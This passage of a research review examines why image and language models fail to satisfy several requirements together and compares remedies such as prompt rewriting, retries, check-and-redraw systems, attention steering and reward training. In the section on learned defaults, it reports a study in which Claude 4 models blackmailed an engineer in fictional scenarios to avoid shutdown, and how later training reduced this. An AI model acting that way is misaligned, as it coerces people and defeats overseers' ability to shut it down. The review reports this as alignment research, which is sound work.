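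The most extreme figure comes from a study by Mittal that Kutomanov describes. Adding a requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 93% to 27%. This counts as dominance only if the maths leaves the format almost unaffected. In the same study, adding a second task lowered compliance with format requirements by between 2% and 21%. A loss of 2% would make this a clear case of dominance, but a loss of 21% would mean that the two requests interfere with each other, though not equally.

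## Which remedies work, and what do they show about the cause?

In image generation, the largest gains come from systems that check each requirement separately and then correct or redraw what failed. Retries or self-correction let language models handle one or two more constraints, but planning doesn't increase the number. These results mostly fit accumulation, in which each requirement has its own chance of failing, better than dominance. But the evidence is indirect, because few of the experiments record whether a requirement fails only when another is present.

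### What each account predicts

The table gives the result you'd expect from each kind of remedy if either account were the whole story.

| What the remedy changes | Dominance | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Emphasising the losing request restores it | Clearer wording helps many requirements a little |
| Number of attempts | The same request keeps losing, so retries help little | Retries help as much as independent chances would |
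| Attention | More attention to the losing request restores it | Little change, unless low attention causes the individual errors |
| Training reward | The model must practise the two requests together | Practising each requirement separately is enough |

A model that can't meet a requirement at all will also fail on every attempt, so useless retries aren't proof of dominance.

### Changing the wording

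In *ConceptMix++* (Gan, Tinaz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote the prompts from ConceptMix, using its own judgments of the resulting images as feedback. The table shows the percentage of images that show every concept correctly.

| Added concepts | DALL·E 3, original | DALL·E 3, rewritten | Stable Diffusion 3.5, original | Stable Diffusion 3.5, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 73.6 | 87.7 |
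| 3 | 46.0 | 60.5 | 35.1 | 51.2 |
| 5 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 27.7 |
| 7 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 6.7 | 12.3 |

Gan and colleagues suggest that the gains shrink on the longest prompts because the models reach the limit of their capacity. Lower starting rates explain much of the shrinkage. DALL·E 3's joint rate grew by about half with both five and seven added concepts, but with seven it started at only 8.5%, so the gain in percentage points was small. An improvement of 3% to 7% in the rate for each concept would produce all four of DALL·E 3's gains, as accumulation predicts.

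Rewriting mostly improved shapes, sizes, textures and positions. It hardly changed how often the requested objects appeared, because most of them were already there, and it did little for counts. Prompts rewritten for DALL·E 3 also worked nearly as well on Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the rewriting wasn't just correcting one model's quirks. (GPT-4o both guided the rewriting and scored the images, so some of the gain may reflect its own preferences.)

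For text, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, add instructions that help to reconcile the existing ones. If a request asks for a comprehensive text within 200 words, the added "bridge" might be to use sections with bullet points for the key details. The method has four steps:

1. Split the request into constraints and generate 11 answers to it.
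2. For each constraint A and each other constraint B, compute a cost: (average score of B − average score of B in answers that meet A) / average score of B.
3. Link the constraints in a tree with the lowest total cost.
4. Write a bridge for each link that costs more than 0.3, which suggests interference, or between −0.3 and 0.3, which suggests no relation.

With GPT-4o, this raised the share of constraints met from 78.9% to 88.7% on IFEval and from 66.7% to 78.6% on ComplexBench, which has more complicated requests. Overall, Zhao and colleagues report 39% fewer violations than with ordinary prompting. They also report that the method used only 24.5% more computation, which is hard to reconcile with generating 11 answers first.

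The bridges account for less than half of the improvement. Without them, the method scored 84.5% and 73.2%, the same as GPT-4o scored when only asked to reflect on its answer. Since unrelated constraints get bridges too, the improvement doesn't show that the constraints were interfering with each other. The cost also has the same weakness as the φ coefficient, because it is zero whenever every answer meets A, however much A harms B.

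Asking for a plan first had no clear benefit in Vasileva's tests. The study compared a prompt that asked for a plan with a control that had the same token limit, using three models. These formulas give the average per-constraint rate for k constraints:

- Control: 93.0% × 0.948^(k − 1)
- Planning: 90.2% × 0.952^(k − 1)

Both are about 64% at eight constraints. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, the joint rate first fell below 50% at seven constraints with planning and at eight without it. Two models always followed the planning instruction and the third followed it 56% of the time, so the models weren't simply ignoring it.

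*When Thinking Fails* (2025) suggests a possible reason why reasoning can make a model worse at following instructions. When this happened, the model generally attended less to the constraints while writing its final answer.

Wording matters much more when instructions conflict, since labelling the constraints and stating which has priority greatly improved obedience in *Control Illusion*.

### More attempts

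If a model meets a whole request with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 20%, at least one of five attempts would succeed 67% of the time. Vasileva compared this prediction with the share of requests for which at least one of five answers met every constraint.

| Model | Largest measured gain | Gain if attempts were independent |
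|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 points | 53 points |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 22 points | 54 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 points | 51 points |

The models achieved about two-fifths of the predicted gain, although nearly all their answers to each request were different. Vasileva concludes that a model tends to repeat its failures.

The same requests do seem to keep failing, but that doesn't mean the same constraint fails each time. The shortfall may also arise just because some requests are harder than others. Suppose p is 40% for half of the requests and zero for the rest. The average is 20%, so the formula predicts 67% success after five attempts, but the true figure is 46%. Vasileva's calculation probably used averages like this, since its predicted gains are close to 53.5 points, the most the formula can give for any p.

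Image models show much the same shortfall. With three added concepts, DALL·E 3 got 46% of its images completely right, and 67% of the prompts had at least one correct image out of five. If the attempts had been independent, 95% of the prompts would have had one, so the actual gain was again about two-fifths of the predicted gain. For prompts with three to seven added concepts, the actual gain was between 39% and 50% of the predicted gain.

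To look for dominance in these retries, you'd first check whether the same requirement fails in all five attempts.

Vasileva also gave models their own answers to check and revise. The joint rate rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but didn't rise for Claude 4.7 Opus. Vasileva argues that self-correction helps most when a model is least reliable on individual constraints. DeepSeek fits that pattern, but Claude doesn't, because it was less reliable than GPT-5.5 and still gained less.

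### Checking and redrawing images

An image system can use extra attempts more efficiently if it identifies what went wrong. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements, such as three cups or a red bowl. Object detectors and other tools mark each one as satisfied, violated or uncertain. The system edits the picture to fix local errors, such as a wrong colour, and usually draws a new one if the layout is wrong. It stops when every requirement is satisfied or after 32 drawings and edits.

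The table shows GenEval 2 prompt scores for the open model FLUX.2-Klein-9B, with average costs per prompt. RAISE is an earlier check-and-repair system that revises its list of requirements as it goes.

| Method | Prompt score | Drawings and edits | Language-model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.2 | 1 | – |
| Best of 32 | 41.6 | 32 | – |
| RAISE | 52.2 | 19.8 | 9.1 |
| EPIC without editing | 64.0 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
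| EPIC | 71.5 | 13.6 | 2.5 |

The version without editing only draws new images, yet it nearly doubles the original score. As in the *GEMS* tests, the model could draw many of these pictures when given more attempts, some rewording and a good check of the results. If one element of a prompt nearly always suppressed another, redrawing would help much less. The best-of-32 method probably did worse partly because it chose the image by a single overall score. Rewording also helped, since EPIC's score fell to 59.7 without it.

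GenEval 2 suits EPIC well because its prompts are made up of the same kinds of element that EPIC checks. On 600 more natural prompts, EPIC satisfied 83.3% of the requirements, compared with 81.1% for a single attempt, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. People who compared images for another set of prompts didn't clearly prefer EPIC's. The checks also recognised only 62% of the requirements that a picture had met, so EPIC sometimes redraws a picture that was already right.

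### Steering attention

Attend-and-Excite restored many missing objects by increasing the model's attention to them. We would expect this if one part of the prompt dominated the rest, but a general shortage of attention would explain it equally well.

*Attend to the Active* (Lv, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses attention differently, for prompts whose instructions apply under different conditions. A customer-service prompt might ask for thanks if a review is good and an apology if it's bad. Only one of these instructions should affect the reply, but the model can still attend to the other.

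Their method first identifies the parts of the request and blocks attention between them. Before each new token, it finds the part that receives the most attention. If that attention is concentrated enough and the choice fits the order of the request, the method treats that part as active and hides the others. Lv and colleagues report that this reduced every type of error they examined, without retraining the model.

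If hiding an inactive instruction improves the answer, that instruction was probably interfering. This is closer to leakage than to dominance, because the instruction wasn't supposed to affect that part of the output. Hiding inactive instructions can't help when all the constraints must hold at once, since none of them is ever inactive.

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* provides better evidence of competition. The researchers started with correct answers, found a constraint that each answer already met, and added that constraint to the prompt. The original answers would still have been correct, but performance fell substantially on maths, code and multi-step questions, even for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the drop could be chance, since a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. The constraints also received more attention in failed cases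 than in successful ones.

*When Thinking Fails* found too little attention to constraints when models failed to follow them, while this study examined failures to do the task. Although the results seem contradictory, both make sense if more attention to the task means less to its constraints, and vice versa. Neither correlation proves this explanation.

Too much steering can make a model give an instruction too much weight. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* warns that this can make answers less accurate and worse written. Its method adjusts the steering strength at each step by comparing the model's output probabilities with and without steering.

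### Changing the training reward

Reinforcement learning can also train an image model to meet all the parts of a prompt. The approach that *Flow-GRPO* (2025) introduced resembles the constraint training of language models. A program scores a group of images for each prompt, and training makes each image more or less likely according to

advantage = (image's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

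The model learns nothing from a group of images that all get the same reward. With an all-or-nothing reward, this happens whenever every image for a prompt fails, so a dominated request might be especially hard to repair this way. Partial credit would help if some images came closer than others to satisfying the request.

According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% after 5,600 training steps. A successor, TempFlow-GRPO, reached 97% in 3,800 steps. Both scores are higher than GPT Image 1's 84%, but they don't show that the trained models follow prompts better in general. Training used GenEval's unreliable checks as the reward, so a model could raise its score partly by drawing objects in a way that GenEval's detector recognises.

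Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, tested whether training gains carry over to other benchmarks. Their method uses a vision-language model as a critic. If a prompt asks for four monkeys and the picture shows three, the critic writes a fuller description of the scene in two versions, identical except for the number. The image model then learns to match

target = prediction for the original prompt + strength × (prediction for the "four" version − prediction for the "three" version)

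The subtraction removes most of the influence of the critic's other additions, such as scenery. The researchers trained on half of the GenEval 2 prompts and tested on the other half and on two benchmarks they hadn't used for training.

| Model | GenEval 2, other half | GenEval | OneIG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 45.3 | 73.9 → 77.3 | 82.9 → 84.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 67.3 → 74.1 | 73.1 → 76.1 |
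| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 76.4 → 77.5 | 79.1 → 80.0 |

All the gains carried over to the new benchmarks, but most were smaller. Some of that difference comes from scoring, because GenEval 2's prompt score multiplies small improvements across many elements.

In a second experiment on Qwen-Image-2512, Li and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning that used only the share of requirements met as its reward. Their method raised the GenEval 2 score from 31.8 to 49.0. The reward-only method lowered it to 27.4 with one image per prompt and raised it to about 38 with four. Feedback on which requirement failed evidently helps when training is short, but the experiment doesn't show how the reward-only method would do after thousands of steps.

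Training on corrections can also create a new default. When the researchers told the critic to add sunset light to every description, two simpler training methods raised the share of test images with sunsets from less than 3% to at least 82%. Training with the subtraction kept that share below 3%.

Text models have a similar problem with transfer. Xu and colleagues note that leading models score near the maximum on IFEval but still do poorly on COMPLEXIF, a newer multi-turn benchmark. *LsrIF* (2026) tries to fit the training reward more closely to the request. If an instruction has an "if" and an "otherwise", only the branch that applies counts towards the reward.

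### Which remedies repair the model?

A remedy repairs the model if the model then does better on the original prompt, at the first attempt and without outside help. Of the remedies here, only training does this. Retries leave the model unchanged and select its best output. EPIC can also edit a picture, but the next picture starts from the same unrepaired model. Rewriting, bridges, attention steering and CoDA make better use of abilities the model already has, and have to be applied again for every request.

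Training and checking can also work together. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-Image-2.1 on a critic's corrections, which raised its first-attempt GenEval 2 score from 13.3 to 40.4. One round of criticism and redrawing after training raised the score to 50.3. But they trained a separate version for each benchmark, so this is weak evidence that the improvement extends to other prompts. In their tests of an earlier model, Qwen-Image-2512, scores on prompts it had already handled well fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100.

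None of these studies tested for dominance before and after training. If training removed dominance, the coaster's pass rate beside the castle would rise towards its pass rate on its own. If training only made the model better at drawing coasters, both rates would rise and the gap could remain.

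## Does dominance predict failure to follow layered instructions?

Nobody has shown that dominance predicts failure to follow layered instructions. No published study appears to have measured both in the same models, and the indirect evidence suggests that a model's score on one would be a weak predictor of its score on the other.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The weakest claim is that the failures look alike. *MultiBanana* (2025), a benchmark in which image models combine several reference pictures, likens its task to instruction following in language models. In both cases, a model must satisfy several requirements at once and may ignore some. Examples of each failure are enough to support this comparison.

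Saying that the two failures share a cause is a stronger claim. To support it, you'd have to change something inside the models, or in their training data, and find that the two failures become more or less common together.

To count as a predictor, a dominance score would have to forecast how well a model follows layered instructions, for models and tasks that were not used to find the relationship. It would also have to do this better than a general measure of ability.

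A correlation between dominance and failure to follow layered instructions wouldn't show that they share a cause, because models that are better at everything will do better on both tests even if the failures are otherwise unrelated. A shared cause could also exist without a correlation. If all models picked up the same defaults from the same web data, this could affect them all equally, leaving no differences between models to correlate.

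### Why the failures might be linked

Learned defaults override stated requirements in both image and language models. Image models draw clock hands at 10:10 even when the prompt asks for another time, and language models tend to write in lowercase when one instruction asks for capitals and another forbids them.

Something similar may happen to rules that a model learned in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in these scenarios they worked as agents with tools. The researchers think the models treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what their pretraining data led them to expect of an AI. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved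 more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and less after training on stories about well-behaved AIs.

*Scale Your Instructions* (2025) found that OmniGen, an image model that takes both text and pictures as input, neglects some parts of requests that contain several instructions. The attention maps of the neglected parts conflicted with the model's response to the input picture, and rescaling the attention improved the results without training. V-Steer uses a comparable method to strengthen the system's instruction in language models. But giving part of a prompt more influence might help with almost any failure to use that part, so the similar remedies are weak evidence of a shared cause.

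In image generation, the closest equivalent to layered instructions is probably a conflict between a reference picture and an instruction about it. *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) includes cases where the reference shows a person in a striking pose and another picture specifies a different pose, which the system should use. Researchers could also test the same systems on ranked written instructions and compare the two sets of failures.

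### Why the causes may differ

Dominance depended on different properties in the image and text experiments. Jeong and Lee made the training pictures more alike without changing their number, which made the castle more dominant. In the experiments behind the law of overshadowing, Zhang and colleagues changed how often each kind of statement appeared, and the more frequent kind dominated.

These results don't contradict each other, because each study varied a property that the other didn't. Perhaps in both cases a concept dominates when its training examples make the output easy to predict, either because the pictures look alike or because the same statement recurs. Until someone tests this guess, we can't use the similarity of a concept's pictures to predict which condition a language model will ignore.

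Models don't always favor the more famous option in text either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists and measured fame by the length, views and external links of each scientist's page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of all questions, but in only 44.6% to 57.1% of the questions that models got wrong, depending on the model and setting. If models favored famous names, the second share should have been above 61.3%. This may be because models know more about famous scientists and can rule them out more easily.

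Failures to follow layered instructions also have causes that can't arise in a prompt like "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster". A language model's choice between two instructions can depend on which role sent each one and whether they arrived in the same message. Failures on long lists of compatible constraints seem to come largely from the number of constraints, so testing which concept overrides another wouldn't help much to explain them.

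### Systems that produce both text and images

A unified multimodal model both writes text and makes pictures. If dominance is linked to failures to follow layered instructions, the link should be easiest to see in these models.

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Its benchmark, GapEval, has 646 questions, each with one version that needs a written answer and another that needs a picture. The instruction-following questions mostly concern changes to an image, which the model either describes or draws. The table shows the percentage of these questions that each system got right. The last column is the product of the text and image scores, which is the share you'd expect to be right in both forms if the two were unrelated.

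| System | Text | Image | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 96 | 90 | 86 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 73 | 78 | 65 | 57 |
| UniPic2 | 67 | 59 | 52 | 39 |
| Bagel | 59 | 76 | 46 | 45 |
| EMU3.5 | 77 | 36 | 33 | 27 |
| Ovis-U1 | 69 | 44 | 29 | 30 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 62 | 47 | 29 | 29 |
| Ming-UniVision | 72 | 36 | 26 | 26 |
| OneCAT | 50 | 41 | 24 | 21 |
| Show-o2 | 70 | 33 | 21 | 23 |
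| OmniGen2 | 10 | 56 | 4 | 5 |

For seven of the 11 systems, the last two columns differ by less than two points. This is surprising, because some questions should be harder than others in both forms, and that alone would raise the "both" column above the last one. The "both" column is clearly higher only for UniPic2, Gemini and EMU3.5.

The systems that follow instructions best in text aren't reliably the best in images. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.2 and drops slightly below zero without GPT-Image-1. These figures are rough because the percentages imply only about 94 questions, and the automatic judge disagreed with people on 8% of a sample of answers.

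GapEval doesn't test competing requests, so it measures neither dominance nor the ability to follow layered instructions. But if success at following an instruction in text is such a poor predictor of success at following it in a picture, there is less reason to expect a more specific weakness to appear in both.

Training in one medium doesn't carry over well either. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on false labels, such as calling a banana an apple. Whether the models learned the labels by describing pictures or by drawing them, their output in the other medium hardly changed.

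Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, found a little more transfer. They taught three models invented facts, such as the number on a fictional jersey, using pictures whose captions left the fact out. SenseNova-U1 then drew the right number 88% of the time but never gave it correctly in text. Across seven kinds of fact, it drew 61% correctly and stated 20% correctly in text, where guessing would get 16%. The other two models did no better than guessing in text. Still, models were often more likely to state a fact if they could draw it, so the two abilities aren't completely separate.

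Two other benchmarks gave similar results. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Zekas et al., 2026) compared what models drew with how they answered questions about the same scenes, using over 31,000 facts from 2,000 photographs. A model's scores for drawing and answering only weakly predicted how often the two agreed. *UReason* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) had models reason in text before drawing, and found that the pictures didn't reliably show what the reasoning had described. All of this evidence concerns facts and descriptions more than competing requests, and most of the systems tested are small open models.

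### How well does one text test predict another?

Model rankings can change even between two tests in the same medium. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o followed single constraints better than GPT-4o mini but, on average, followed the priority order less often.

They can also change between one constraint and many. In the tests by Vasileva, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 10 points above the average for 15 models when it had only one constraint to follow, but 17 points below it with twelve. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third for meeting every constraint at once but eleventh for meeting individual constraints. (Missing answer tags and the output limit explain part of these reversals.)

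*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, from January 2026, allows a better check because it tested 21 models. The researchers gave each model about 2,500 problems in maths, code and questions that require several facts, and kept the ones it solved. From each correct answer they extracted five constraints, on its length, keywords, style, method and structure. For example, if a solution had eight sentences, the new prompt might ask for eight. They checked 200 of the constraints by hand, and 195 matched the original answer.

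In the table, "accuracy" is the percentage of problems the model solved without added constraints, and "retained" is the percentage of those problems it still solved with the constraints added. IFEval is the older benchmark of checkable constraints.

| Model | IFEval | Accuracy | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5 | 69.0 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.5 | 64.6 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 82.4 | 61.9 | 82.3 |
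| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9 | 63.9 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9 | 65.4 | 76.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5 | 54.8 | 64.9 |

A high IFEval score doesn't guarantee that a model can follow constraints and still do the task, but the scores have some predictive value. Across all 21 models, they correlate with the retained percentage at about 0.55. Plain accuracy correlates more strongly, at about 0.74, so general ability may account for much of the IFEval correlation. It could easily also account for much of any correlation between dominance and how well models follow layered instructions.

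In one comparison, six models failed an average of 10.6% of the maths problems they had previously solved when the prompt included constraints. They failed 5.4% when the researchers only reworded the problems to make them longer, so about half of the drop may have nothing to do with constraints. Some of the remaining failures were correct solutions in the wrong format.

In the keyword experiment described earlier, the models included over 94% of the required keywords but retained only 84% of their solved problems. This effect is one-sided, like dominance, but much milder than in the castle and coaster examples.

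Telling the six models to put the correct solution first and the constraints second raised the retained percentage only from 89.4% to 89.9%. In tests of conflicting instructions by Geng and colleagues, stressing the priority of the system's instruction helped only a little more, raising average obedience from about 25% to 32%.

### Written behaviour specifications

A behaviour specification such as OpenAI's Model Spec contains dozens of principles, and a model may have to weigh several of them in one answer. Developers mostly teach these principles in training, so they don't need to be in the prompt.

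*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 20 prompts for each statement. A model from each developer also judged its own answers against that developer's document. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

Compliance varied a lot between statements. Claude models did well on OpenAI's specification overall but poorly on its rule that refusals should be short, because they tended to explain themselves at length. The test prompts didn't tell the Claude models about this rule, so the low score isn't evidence that a default overrode it. Some low scores came from the wording of the rules. Under one statement, the assistant should give only generic advice and a disclaimer in an emergency, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR.

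SpecEval scores one statement at a time, so it can't show whether a model consistently favours some principles over others. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* by generating over 300,000 requests in which two values compete and giving them to 12 models. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

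The models' choices did follow fairly consistent preferences. Ethical responsibility appeared more often in responses from Claude models, efficiency in those from OpenAI's models, and emotional depth in those from Gemini and Grok. Models from the same developer differed on other values, such as business effectiveness and social equity.

These preferences resemble constraint bias, but the study doesn't show that they cause failures. The researchers used another language model to identify the values expressed in the answers, and counted those rather than the principles the answers broke. They also didn't test whether a preference overrides the official order, which would require stating a priority between two values and then reversing it.

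Some of the failures probably came from the specification itself. All five OpenAI models broke the Model Spec in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. In one such scenario, refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions and helping broke a safety principle, so no answer could have satisfied both, as with the impossible prompts in Vasileva's tests. The three judge models agreed only 68% to 77% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain.

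### When training breaks the prediction

A test score can also stop predicting other behaviour once developers train on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios very similar to those in their test. On average, the model's rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning. However, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

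A quite different dataset, in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked better. It matched the improvement on the test scenarios with a small fraction of the training text and produced the best overall result on an audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

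The same thing could happen to a dominance benchmark. A developer could train an image model on hundreds of landmarks printed on household objects, and its DvD scores would improve. Those scores might then be no guide to how the model handles other pairs of concepts, let alone to how models handle system messages.

### A study that would settle the question

The study would need more systems than GapEval's 11, and all of them should produce both text and images. With 11 systems, a correlation has to be above about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while with 30, about 0.36 is enough.

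Each system would get 100 pairs of compatible requests, such as the castle and the coaster. For each pair, it would make 50 pictures from each of four prompts: the castle alone, the coaster alone, and both together in either order. It would then do the same in text, for example by writing a product description that has to identify the castle and describe the coaster. For requests A and B,

dominance of A over B = (pass rate of B alone − pass rate of B beside A) − (pass rate of A alone − pass rate of A beside B)

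A large positive value could also come from a big loss for B and a smaller but real loss for A, so the researchers should report both losses. They should also pair each request with something bland, like the spoon, to find systems that have trouble with any second object.

The next step would be to put the same requests in layers. The system message might require a coaster in every picture while the user asks for Neuschwanstein Castle, and then the two requests would switch places. This would show whether the castle request still overrides the coaster request when the coaster request has higher authority.

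A real test of whether dominance predicts layered failures would use layered tasks that share nothing with the first set, such as conflicts over language, length or tool use. Researchers would test each conflict with both orders of priority, then make two forecasts of priority adherence for systems left out of the analysis. The first would use only general ability and how often each system meets single requests, and the second would add the dominance scores. If the second forecast isn't more accurate, dominance doesn't usefully predict layered failures.

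To look for a shared cause, they would fine-tune copies of one open system on four sets of castle pictures (many similar, many varied, few similar and few varied). They would do the same with written descriptions of the castle. This would separate the effects of frequency and uniformity, which the existing experiments don't do, and show whether either one matters in both media. They would then repeat the layered tests on every copy, and test single requests to detect general damage from the training. If the castle becomes more dominant and the system also starts to ignore higher-priority instructions that it can still follow when they are given alone, the two failures share a cause. If only the dominance scores change, that cause of dominance doesn't explain the layered failures.
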